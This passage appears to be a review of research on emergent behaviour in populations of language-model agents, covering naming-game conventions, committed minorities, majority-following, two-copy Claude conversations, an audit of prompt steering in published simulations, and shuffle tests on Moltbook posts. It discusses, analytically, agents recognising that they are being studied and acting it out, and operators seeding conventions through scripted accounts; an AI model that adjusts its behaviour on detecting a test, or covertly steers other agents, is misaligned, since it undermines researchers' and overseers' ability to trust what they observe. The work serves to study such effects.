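| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without outside pressure. On all three Llama models, M was harder to overturn than Q, as expected from their group bias. With Claude, overturning either one took five agents, which fits with how weak the evidence was that Claude had a group bias.

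In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%. Only Claude's is close to that, and 67% is a majority. The Llama 3 results come from three runs per condition and agents with a shorter memory, so they are less certain and not strictly comparable with the others.

The committed agents' behaviour was entirely scripted. The other agents changed through interaction, switching only after they met partners who played the new letter. On a live network, an operator with a few persistent accounts could in principle start a custom that other agents then keep up. An observer who arrived later would see agents following it without instructions and might miss how it began. Starting a custom is easier in this game than it would be elsewhere, because agents lose points whenever they fail to match and have no other reason to prefer either letter.

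### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have read about such experiments in training. An agent that recognises a coordination game knows how people are supposed to behave in it and may reproduce that behaviour. This would look the same as a convention arising spontaneously.

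Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the labels would help, because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. They suggest inventing a new game, but acknowledge that it is hard to design one whose results would still be informative about human behaviour.

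They also objected that the simulation's code reduces an agent's options to the last matched word after a success, which would make it trivial that the agent chooses that word again.

The original team answered both points. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), they defend the rule about matched words as a standard part of the naming game and argue that it cannot explain agreement across a population, since different pairs first match on different words. Their later study offers a better answer. In that study, an agent's memory dropped its oldest interaction when full and both words always remained available, yet populations nearly always agreed.

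On training data, Flint Ashery and colleagues make several arguments:

- When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. The models also recommended locking in the first successful choice, which would leave a population divided if every agent did it.
- Knowing the game does not reveal which letter will win. Populations developed a bias even between random six-character strings that single agents chose equally often.
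- Once everyone agrees, the textbook strategy is to keep the convention, yet committed minorities overturned it.
- Llama 3.1 populations dropped an established convention on their own, which no textbook account of the game would lead one to expect.

The argument from committed minorities is weaker than it looks, because experiments on tipping points are also in the published literature, and models could be reproducing their results. The thresholds are stronger evidence against this, since models reproducing the human result should tip near 25%, and most had thresholds far from that.

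The two sides are partly answering different questions. Each agent roughly repeats a success and switches after a failure. It may well have learned this rule in training, and the reply does not rule that out. But the rule does not determine which letter the population agrees on, and an agent cannot recall from training what its next partner will play. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is strongest against using these populations as evidence about people, and much weaker against the claim that the agents' agreement depended on their interaction.

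#### A test on twelve smaller models

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, examined the dispute using twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. At first the results seemed to support the sceptics. In the naming game, six models agreed at the earliest point the program could detect. Detailed records survived for five of these, and for each, both agents chose the first name in the list in all of the first twenty interactions.

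However, every agent had received the ten names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, up from 50. They still settled on the same name as before, so the models shared a preference for the name itself, and its place at the top of the list had sped up agreement. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

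Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, and their agents often failed to match in the early rounds, so their result does not have this problem. Details that are easy to overlook can greatly affect the results. Giving agents their persona as a table instead of a sentence stopped one model, Phi-3, from forming conventions at all.

Bin Tareaf also found that whether a model recognised an experiment did not predict how it behaved. This counts against the simplest version of Barrie and Törnberg's objection, although a model could follow a learned pattern without being able to name it. The agents kept agreeing even when Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs to reward mismatches. Bin Tareaf treats this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the agents were not responding to the payoffs.

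### A thousand agents and two letters

The naming game rewards agents for matching, but a second experiment, described in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), removed that reward. Öz (2026) covered the study for the news site ScienceAlert in August, in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The study circulated as a preprint before *Science Advances* published it in 2026, so its ten models, from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, are fairly old.

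Half the agents start with the opinion k and half with z, which are meaningless letters. The program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current letters, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The program then updates that agent's letter and picks another agent. Agents have no memory, and the list leaves out their own letter. The prompt contains no reward and no request to agree.

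Agents mostly followed the majority, and De Marzo and colleagues found a formula for how strongly. Let *m* be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which the paper calls the majority force, measures the pull of the majority. In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. If β is 0, the agent ignores the others and has a 50% chance of joining the majority. If β is 1, the chance is about 60%, the same as the majority's share. If β is 3, it is 77%. So when β is above 1, agents exaggerate a small majority, and the lead tends to grow from one choice to the next.

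A lasting majority is easier to reach than unanimity. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 0.25% when β is 3. That hardly matters among 50 agents, but among 1,000 it means two or three dissenters at any time. The expected number of dissenters falls below one only when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this threshold, full agreement requires a rare coincidence, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the group.

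For most models, β also falls as the group gets larger, so each has a group size beyond which its agents practically never reach full agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they studied. The weaker models Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached full agreement in 20 simulations with 50 agents each.

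De Marzo told Öz that every model tested "obeys the same mathematical law". In the preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception, as it tended to go slightly against small majorities. There were also few runs with the largest groups. The time GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree, for example, was measured in only one run with 1,000 agents.

#### What the agents had to go on

No agent had instructions to conform, but the only information in the prompt that could guide its choice was what everyone else had chosen. An agent could not remember its earlier choice, and neither letter was inherently better. The prompt also called the others "all your friends", which might encourage agreement, though the more capable models behaved much the same when the researchers used other wordings, such as "people".

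When the options were labelled "yes" and "no", models strongly preferred "yes", whatever the majority chose. With letters as labels, the preference was only slight, and the researchers removed it by randomly swapping the two labels during the run. A preference for one letter is therefore unlikely to have caused the agreement.

A researcher could measure the formula with a single agent by showing it invented lists, so conformity is better described as a trained-in tendency under these conditions. Unanimity is emergent because it appears only when each agent's answer goes into the lists that other agents read. Someone who knows a model's β can predict whether a group will agree, but not which letter it will choose.

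The paper compares the limits it reports with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, which it puts at about 200. The comparison means little, since these agents had no relationships and could read everyone's position in a list. De Marzo was more cautious in the interview with Öz, saying the results show "a basic ingredient" and not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

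### Two copies of one model

The third kind of experiment has no game and almost no instructions. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk, with opening prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic described the results in the model's system card, the testing report published with the model in May 2025.

In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-empty messages representing silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had arisen without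 intentional training. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, the person who ran the experiments described the same progression, which they had been startled to find in basically every conversation.

#### A tendency that conversation amplifies

Consciousness came up before the copies had influenced each other. In the conversation that Anthropic presents as representative, the first copy suggests discussing "our experiences as AI models" in its first message. The second copy had not yet written anything, so the suggestion must have come from the model's training and whatever the opening prompt contained.

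The later stages depended more on the exchange. Each message becomes part of the text that the other copy continues, and since both have the same leanings, neither is likely to change the subject. If one reply is slightly warmer or more mystical than the last, the next starts from there. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to asking an image model to copy its own picture repeatedly, which turns a slight bias into a gross distortion. A human user would normally interrupt this by asking for something else.

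Anthropic's own variations support this account. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but typically not having reached the spiritual stage. Reaching that stage therefore depended partly on the researchers' decision to keep the conversation going. Claude also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role, so it did not need complete freedom to get there, although it may have needed a long exchange.

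A single model can produce similar talk without a partner. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), models from several companies reported subjective experiences after being prompted to keep attending to their own processing. Because the prompts directed the models towards themselves, this result does not show that a model left alone would arrive at such claims.

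#### Newer models

If the drift comes from training, changing the model should change where conversations end up. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
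| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | about 50% |

The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than the 90–100% in its system card, probably because the later analysis assigned each conversation one main topic, while the system card counted any conversation that explored consciousness or the model's existence. The change between models is clearer. Every pair consisted of two copies of the same model in a similar set-up, but later models settled on other subjects. The subject therefore depends on the model, and conversation between copies does not in itself lead to discussion of consciousness.

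Models other than Claude also reach the spiritual ending. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort dialogues into six phases, the last two of which correspond to the bliss state. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself all reached those phases in the first half of the dialogue. The final messages still clustered by model, with some overlap. The similar endings could have a common source in training, because the companies' training data may overlap or some models may have learned from text that other models wrote.

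Pairing one copy of the model with a scripted partner that gives friendly but neutral replies would show how much the second copy contributes to the escalation. If the conversation still became spiritual, the model could escalate by building on its own earlier messages. If the conversation stayed ordinary, the escalation would depend on a partner with the same tendencies.

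## Audits of the prompts behind published simulations

The instructions in a simulation can produce part of a result that looks emergent, as the role descriptions did in Emergence AI's towns. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 42 published studies for this and related faults, and found at least one fault in 90.7% of them. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* is much larger, covering 576 simulations from 350 papers that came out between December 2022 and May 2026. The auditors also reran five of the simulations with altered prompts, and report that the original findings often disappeared or reversed.

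### The six criteria

The auditors developed their criteria during a pilot review of 39 papers and publicly registered their plan for the full review before starting it. Three language models then screened 2,575 records by majority vote and kept 350 papers. The models' decisions matched those of human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled records.

The table gives the six criteria, whose initials make up the name PIMMUR.

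| Criterion | What it requires | A design that fails | Simulations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | Agents have only a name and a number of friends | 85.4% |
| Interaction | What one agent does reaches another | The prompt states that ten peers chose option A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from round to round | Each agent acts only once | 83.5% |
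| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not push agents towards the result | Agents have orders to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell what the study is testing | A famous game appears in its textbook form | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers check claims about people against data from people | The only comparison is with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations, or 2.4%, met all six criteria. The number is low mainly because more than half of the simulations failed each of the last three. If passing one criterion had no bearing on passing another, about 4% would have met all six, based on the shares in the table. The auditors regard the shares as upper bounds because they left out simulations whose papers gave too little information to judge, and they suspect these would have failed more often.

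Only some of the criteria are relevant to emergence. Realism matters for claims about people, but a group pattern among agents can be emergent whether or not people behave the same way. Identical agents fail the Profile criterion, but they are useful for studying emergence because any differences that develop between them cannot come from their personas. A simulation can also meet every criterion even if its researchers planted the main event. Smallville met all six in the pilot review, although its researchers had planted the party.

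### Whether models recognise the experiment

Barrie and Törnberg objected that models may recognise the naming game, and the same objection could apply to other simulations. To measure recognition, the auditors gave the instructions from each simulation to six recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They then asked each model to forget the instructions and work out what the user was trying to do. The model had to say whether the set-up copied a known social experiment and name the phenomenon under study. Three language models marked the answers, counting an answer as correct only if it named the phenomenon and described how it works.

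On average, the six models identified a simulation's purpose in 65.2% of cases. A simulation failed the criterion if at least three of the models identified its purpose, and 62.3% of simulations failed. Recognition was highest, at 95%, for games about dividing a sum of money, which are among the best-known experiments in economics. The rate was only 25% for open-ended societies like Smallville, which have no single phenomenon to name.

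These figures show what a model can work out when asked. The question itself suggests that there is an experiment to identify, a hint that an agent in the middle of a simulation does not get. Many of the original agents also ran on older models than the six tested. Even a model that recognises an experiment may not act on it, and recognition did not predict behaviour in Bin Tareaf's tests.

The auditors warn that the problem is growing as models improve, citing a pilot review in which older models recognised only 50.8% of cases. That is plausible, but the older models were tested on 39 papers and the newer ones on 576 simulations, so part of the increase may come from differences in the studies selected.

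### Whether the prompt steers the agents

The auditors count an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would probably disappear. In a study of rumours, for example, an instruction to be sceptical could count as steering, but an instruction to talk to one's neighbours would not, because the simulation needs it. Rerunning each simulation without the instruction would be the most reliable test, but the auditors could not do this for 576 simulations. Instead, they gave the same six models each simulation's prompts and stated goal, and asked whether anything in the prompts steered agents towards that goal. They told the models not to count personality descriptions, plain information about other agents or rules about the format of answers as steering.

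The models found steering in 50.6% of cases on average, but their standards differed widely. GPT-5.6 found it in 72.0% of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in only 26.9%. Two of the auditors also judged 33 simulations themselves, from 20 randomly chosen papers, and compared their verdicts with the models' using Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

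Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The average across the six models was 0.49, with a low of 0.24 for Gemini and a high of 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. If a model and a human each found fault with half of the prompts, they would disagree on half of them by chance, and on about a quarter at a kappa of 0.49. A model's verdict on any one study is therefore weak evidence.

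The overall failure rate is probably more reliable than the individual verdicts. Human judges in the pilot review also failed about half of the papers. The models tended to flag personality descriptions that the human judges accepted, even though the instructions allowed them. Some failures are also hard to avoid. Only 5.9% of simulations of persuasion and debate passed, presumably because a study of persuasion needs an agent instructed to persuade.

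### One line in a fake-news simulation

The rerun of a fake news simulation shows the effect of a steering instruction most clearly. It had 30 agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with different names, ages and personality traits. Two initially believed a false news story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent discussed the story with three others, updated its memory, tweeted about it, and recorded whether it believed the story as a 1 or a 0.

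The auditors compared three versions of the prompt that asked agents to update their opinion:

- **Original line:** "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency." The prompt went on to explain that the agent should be readier to believe information that fitted its existing beliefs, and more sceptical of information that did not.
- **Line removed:** The prompt was otherwise the same.
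- **Line reversed:** The agent should be readier to believe information that contradicted its existing beliefs, and more sceptical of information that fitted them.

The auditors ran each version three times with each of six news stories. On average, 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end with the original line and 32.8% without it, a difference of 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). The paper's p-value of 0.011 does not match the test statistic printed beside it, which implies a value below 0.001, but the difference is statistically significant either way. When the auditors reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the difference fell to 16.1 points (interval 8.2 to 24.1).

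The original line clearly raised belief in the story, though it is less clear how. Twenty-eight of the 30 agents started out not believing the story, so the original line, taken literally, should have kept them sceptical, and the reversed line should have made them easier to convince. Yet agents without the line behaved more like those with the reversed line than like those with the original. The auditors report that agents with the original line repeated it in their reasoning and then endorsed the story. The mention of human bias may have prompted the model to play a gullible person, regardless of the rest of the instruction.

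The auditors write that belief convergence "largely collapsed" once the line was removed. That is too strong, since about a third of the agents still ended up believing a story that only two in 30 had believed at the start. Some of this may be emergent, with belief spreading between agents in conversation, but some agents may have found the story plausible on their own. Asking each agent about the story before it had spoken to anyone would have helped to separate these explanations.

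The model's knowledge from training also affected the results. Without the line, agents asked for independent verification and drew on that knowledge. When the story made a scientific claim, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, all 30 agents rejected it within five rounds in nearly every run.

### Friends and enemies

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed social balance, a theory about groups of three, in 1946. It holds that people are uncomfortable when, for example, two of their friends dislike each other, and that they change their opinions until the tension is gone. A group is balanced if all three are friends, or if two are friends and both are enemies of the third. A looser version also counts three mutual enemies as balanced.

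Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, tested this with groups of three agents. Each agent had a positive or negative view of each of the other two, which gives 64 possible patterns, and the agents could revise their views ten times. Only five of the 64 patterns are balanced, so a random pattern would be balanced about 8% of the time. Groups running on Llama 3 70B ended up balanced in 18.75% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up. Under one rule for updating views, all groups reached balance when the prompt called the views "appraisals", but only 18.75% did when that one word was changed to "opinions".

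In this design, the agent read in its prompt who liked whom and chose whether its new opinion would be negative or positive. The auditors instead gave the agents names and personalities and let them talk, so each agent had to infer from the conversation who got on with whom. The agents then described their opinions in their own words, and software classified the descriptions as positive or negative. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, a difference of 26.3 points (interval 21.0 to 31.6), with 640 runs of each version. The 60.7% is surprising because the auditors appear to have used the wording and rule for which Cisneros-Velarde reported 18.75%.

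The auditors conclude that the agents recognised Heider's theory from the prompt and acted it out. They say that agents in the original design often mentioned the theory in their reasoning. Cisneros-Velarde had searched for signs of this and found very few. The phrase "social balance" appeared in 3 of 230,400 explanations by Llama 3 70B, and "structural balance" in none. "Dissonance", another term from the theory, was more common, appearing in up to 13.8% of explanations in one set-up. An agent could follow the theory without naming it, but these counts suggest that open recognition was rarer than the auditors imply.

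The drop may also have other causes. The conversation hid information that agents need to restore balance, such as who has quarrelled. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the auditors describe agents that noticed a quarrel between two friends and stayed friends with both. When the auditors introduced their changes step by step, conversation alone made hardly any difference. Adding varied personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 points, and also hiding the purpose brought the total drop to 26. About half of the effect therefore seems to come from the personalities, which have little to do with recognising a theory.

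The remaining 34.4% is well above 8%, but it does not show a preference for balance either, because friendlier agents could also produce it. The auditors found that agents in the new version were friendlier, and a group in which everyone likes everyone counts as balanced. If each of the six opinions in a group were independently positive 84% of the time, about 35% of groups would be balanced even if no agent considered how the others felt about each other.

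### Rumours and herds

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, had 15 agents pass a message down a chain, as in the children's game of telephone, with an instruction to do so "as accurately as possible". The auditors ran 100 chains with this phrase, 100 without it, and 100 in which agents had to be as inaccurate as possible. They measured how close in meaning each message was to the original text. Without the phrase, similarity fell by an extra 0.011 per step on a scale where 1 means identical (p < 0.0001), which would add up to roughly 0.16 over 15 steps.

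The auditors take this faster decay as the agents' natural tendency to distort. But their version still told agents to use their own words, which rules out copying the message exactly. It is also doubtful that the distortion depends on a group, because all the agents in a chain ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one model repeatedly paraphrasing its own output might distort the message just as much.

They also found "no statistical difference" between chains without the phrase and chains whose agents were told to be inaccurate. The estimated difference was 0.044 (p = 0.079), which corresponds to an interval from about −0.005 to 0.093. That range includes zero, but also differences much larger than the 0.011 they had just called significant. The 0.044 and the 0.011 may measure different things, such as the starting level and the rate of decay. Either way, failing to detect a difference does not show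 that the agents behaved the same way.

The rerun on herd behaviour used multiple-choice questions. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had an agent answer a question, then showed it other agents' answers and recorded whether it switched. The auditors replaced the list of answers with a four-turn conversation in which the other agents had instructions to favour a particular answer. Using GPT-4o mini and 2,152 questions, they found less switching than in the original design and reported an odds ratio of 1.54. For example, if 20% of agents switched after a conversation, about 28% would switch after seeing a list.

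The effect is modest, and the evidence for it is incomplete. The paper gives no confidence interval, and the statistical model in its methods section has no term for which version an agent was in, so it is unclear where the ratio comes from. The result also fits with Cho and colleagues' earlier report that conformity depends heavily on how the other agents' answers are presented. They wanted to adjust conformity so that groups of agents work together better. A list of answers is a realistic input for that purpose, because software that coordinates several agents can pass on their answers in this form.

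### A pattern that survived

The last rerun was of a growing friendship network. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) added agents one at a time and had each newcomer choose friends from a list of existing members' names and friend counts. They were looking for a scale-free network, in which most members have few links and a small number, the hubs, have very many. The share of members with *k* links in such a network is proportional to *k*<sup>−α</sup>, and a smaller α means more extreme hubs. At first the model favoured certain names, which made the networks far too centralised, and the researchers had to shuffle the names to remove this bias.

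The auditors hid the friend counts. Each newcomer instead had a short conversation with every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose friends from those impressions. This takes far more calls to the model, so the auditors stopped at 300 agents, compared with 2,500 in the original. The distribution of friends per agent was still broad. They estimated α at 1.90 for the original design and 2.13 for their own, a difference of 0.23 (interval −0.37 to 0.84), and neither network's distribution differed detectably from a scale-free one. The interval is wide, so hubs could still be considerably more dominant in one network than in the other.

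The formation of hubs is the only one of the five findings that held up, but its cause may have changed. In the original simulation, newcomers could see who was popular and choose them for that reason. In the redesigned version they could not, so something else must have produced the hubs. All the newcomers talked to the same members and chose partly on qualities such as friendliness, so members with likeable personas may have gained friends from the start. In that case, the personas largely determined who became a hub. De Marzo and colleagues also found a broad distribution of connections when they showed agents only names, apparently because the model chose some names more often than others. Since such different causes can produce the same distribution, its presence in a network of agents is weak evidence of how the agents influenced one another.

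### How far the reruns can be generalised

The auditors picked papers that broke the Minimal-Control or Unawareness criterion, had released complete code, and compared their agents with people. These conditions are sensible for a demonstration but do not produce a representative sample, so the results cannot show what share of the other 571 simulations would change in the same way. At least four of the reruns also used models from 2023 and 2024, while the recognition test used models from 2026, so the models that recognised the experiments were not the ones whose behaviour changed.

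The fake-news and telephone reruns each changed one instruction, so they give good evidence about that instruction's effect. In the other three reruns, the auditors changed several things together, including what agents knew and how they communicated. A different result in those reruns shows that the finding depends on the design, but not which fault in the original was responsible. The auditors introduced the changes in steps only in the social balance experiment.

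Some differences between versions may be unrelated to the criteria, because small changes in wording can also alter a simulation. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, describe a simulated echo chamber in which many agents end up in different clusters from one run to the next. They propose that researchers vary their design choices and report which results stay the same, with the strictest checks for results meant to guide policy. The auditors checked the fake-news and network experiments this way by rewording the prompts, and their conclusions held in both.

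Personas are harder to audit because a persona is itself a set of instructions. The auditors treat personality as part of a realistic agent and told the models not to count it as steering. Under that rule, a prompt that tells all agents to be suspicious of news could fail, while one that gives every agent a suspicious personality could pass, even if the agents then behaved identically. The auditors acknowledge part of this difficulty, saying that giving most agents selfish personalities would break the Minimal-Control criterion in a general study of cooperation, but not in a study of how selfish people cooperate. The behaviour is prompted in both cases, however, so the audit may underestimate how much of the published behaviour came from instructions.

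### Imitating people and studying agents

The audit's evidence is strongest against using these simulations as substitutes for research on people. Nearly two thirds of the studies it could assess on this point had no human data for comparison, and results often changed when the auditors reran simulations with altered prompts. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) does include human data. In that study, 391 people gave their views on subjects such as universal basic income, saw three messages from peers, and gave their views again. For each person, an agent received their profile and the same messages and had to predict their response. The models did poorly at this step, on which many simulations of online debate depend.

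The auditors state that their criteria do not apply to studies that only test whether a group of AI agents behaves in a certain way. In such a study, the agents may behave as they do because the model recognises the experiment, and this is not necessarily a flaw. If agents avoid their friends' enemies because the model was trained on text about Heider's balance theory, they may do the same outside the laboratory, and the behaviour would then be a tendency learned in training.

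Steering matters in both kinds of research. If a prompt asks for the behaviour a study reports, nobody can call the result emergent until someone runs the simulation without that instruction. This applies to about half of the published simulations, by the audit's rough count. Some of those findings may well hold up without it, as the network did and as part of the fake-news effect did.

To prevent models from recognising the experiments, the auditors suggest using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, since that text should contain nothing about later experiments. If groups of such agents still reached social balance, they could not be reproducing Heider's theory from memory, though they could still have learned from older books that the enemy of an enemy is a friend.

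## Statistical tests for group behaviour

The auditors of published simulations had the researchers' prompts and code. Researchers studying a live network usually have only the public record, but a statistical test can show whether agents behave more alike than they would without contact.

### Shuffling a record

Suppose two agents run on the same model and share a persona file that describes them as interested in security. Each posts once a day for ten days, eight times about security and twice about something else. Their topics match on eight days. If each agent had chosen between the two kinds of topic by tossing a coin, they would be expected to match on about five days, so eight looks like coordination.

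A fairer comparison takes into account how much both agents like security. A researcher can keep the first agent's posts in order, put the other's ten posts in random order many times, and count the matching days each time. Shuffling preserves how often each agent writes about security but breaks any link between their posts on a given day. Only three results are possible here:

| Matching days | Share of shuffles |
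|---|---|
| 6 | 62% |
| 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 2% |

Eight or more matches occur in 38% of shuffles, so the number in the real record is not unusual. The agents looked coordinated because they had the same favourite subject.

This is a permutation test, and the shuffled records are its null model. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the real one, here 0.38. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) explains that researchers count the real record among the possibilities, so 5,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/5,001.

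Suppose the two agents match on all ten days, which happens in only 2% of shuffles. Influence could explain this, but so could a shared instruction. The persona file might also contain an instruction to write a weekly summary on Sundays, and the two posts on other subjects might both fall on Sundays. The agents would then match without reading each other. The shuffle moved Sunday posts to other days, so it removed the effect of the shared instruction as well as any influence. If the researcher swaps Sundays only with Sundays and other days only with other days, every shuffled record also matches on all ten days, so the match is no longer evidence of influence.

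### Influence and shared causes

In *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks* (2008), Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian used shuffling to test whether users of the photo-sharing site Flickr copied the tags their friends put on photos. They examined 1,700 tags, using 16 months of data on about 340,000 users. Friends tended to use the same tags. The researchers kept the friendships and the set of people who had used each tag, but shuffled the dates on which those people first used it. If friends copied each other, one friend's first use should often follow another's, and shuffling should weaken the correlation. The correlation hardly changed, so they concluded that influence was an unlikely explanation. Friends may instead use the same tags because they share interests, or live in the same city and photograph the same landmarks.

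They did find a hint of copying in misspellings. A related test, which reversed the direction of friendship links, showed slightly stronger signs of influence for "grafitti" than for "graffiti", and stronger still for the rarer "graffitti". They compared this to a teaching assistant finding the same mistakes in two pieces of homework. Likewise, an odd error shared by several agents would be better evidence of copying than a common phrase, unless the error is in a file they all read.

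The shuffle test assumes that, without influence, the dates of first use are independent draws from a single distribution. This assumption fails if, for example, a news story reaches one circle of friends on one day. Shuffling the dates can then weaken the correlation even without influence. A correlation that doesn't weaken is therefore good evidence against influence, but one that does is less reliable evidence for influence.

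Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that observation alone generally cannot separate influence from similarity when people choose their friends partly by unrecorded traits that also affect their behaviour. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey. Joey may have inspired him, the two may have become friends because both are thrill-seekers, or the bridge may be collapsing. To tell influence from similarity, researchers need either strong assumptions or data on the traits. For AI agents, the unrecorded traits usually include the model and the persona file.

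### References to capabilities on Moltbook

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) applied a timestamp shuffle to 370,737 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. It shares several authors with the study of Moltbook's instruction files. The researchers used keywords to find references to 47 capabilities, meaning tools or techniques an agent might use, and classed each as benign (such as Python), dual-use (such as trading) or risky (such as software exploits). At least one capability was mentioned by 18,350 agents, though a mention does not show that the agent could use it.

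The researchers shuffled the timestamps of the references 1,000 times, without changing which agent had posted in which community. The table shows the results and the share of the 18,350 agents that mentioned each type.

| Type of capability | Agents mentioning it | Reproduction number | p-value from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 57% | 2.33 | 0.005 |
| Dual-use | 72% | 3.53 | below 0.001 |
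| Risky | 21% | 1.26 | 0.993 |

References to benign and dual-use capabilities clustered in time more than expected under the null model, but references to risky capabilities did not. The p-value for risky capabilities was 0.993, meaning that about 993 of the 1,000 shuffles were at least as clustered as the real data, so these references were, if anything, unusually spread out. Their timing gives no sign that agents picked them up from one another.

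The clustering of the other references could come from agents copying each other, or from anything else that led several agents to mention the same tool at about the same time, such as a product release or an operator starting a batch of agents from one template. The shuffle could also make the real data look clustered by comparison. Agents were joining Moltbook throughout the 12 days, so unless the researchers prevented it, the shuffle could give an agent a reference dated before it had joined. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that similar prompts could explain the pattern. They also argue that nobody can tell from a single post whether an operator directed it.

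#### A reproduction number that always exceeds 1

In epidemiology, the reproduction number R₀ is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population with no immunity. A disease can spread if it is above 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated it as

R₀ = 1 / (1 − f)

where *f* is the share of agents that had mentioned a capability by the end of the period. This gives a number above 1 whenever anyone has mentioned it at all. If 20% of agents write about Python only because their operators are programmers, R₀ is 1.25, although nothing has spread. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that values above 1 are automatic and say that the differences between categories are what matter. But those differences only restate how many agents mentioned each type.

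They also report that the references "resist suppression", because R₀ stayed above 1 when they modelled a 70% cut in transmission together with faster recovery. By the rule they state, the cut in transmission would lower R₀ by 70%, to about 0.70 for benign capabilities and 0.38 for risky ones. They report 1.09 and 1.03, which match the results of reducing *f* and applying the formula again. The finding of resistance therefore also seems to come from the formula, which cannot give a result below 1.

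#### Spread without a null model

Apparent spread is much easier to find without a null model. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports 10,323 "cascades" in Moltbook's first three and a half weeks. It defines a cascade as any set of posts by at least two agents that share a phrase of two to five words, and treats the earliest post as the source. It describes no shuffled baseline. The phrase "my human" would qualify, even though agents could have taken it from Moltbook's own instructions. Agents that have read the same file can easily repeat a five-word phrase without copying each other, though Yee and Koh consider such independent repetition unlikely.

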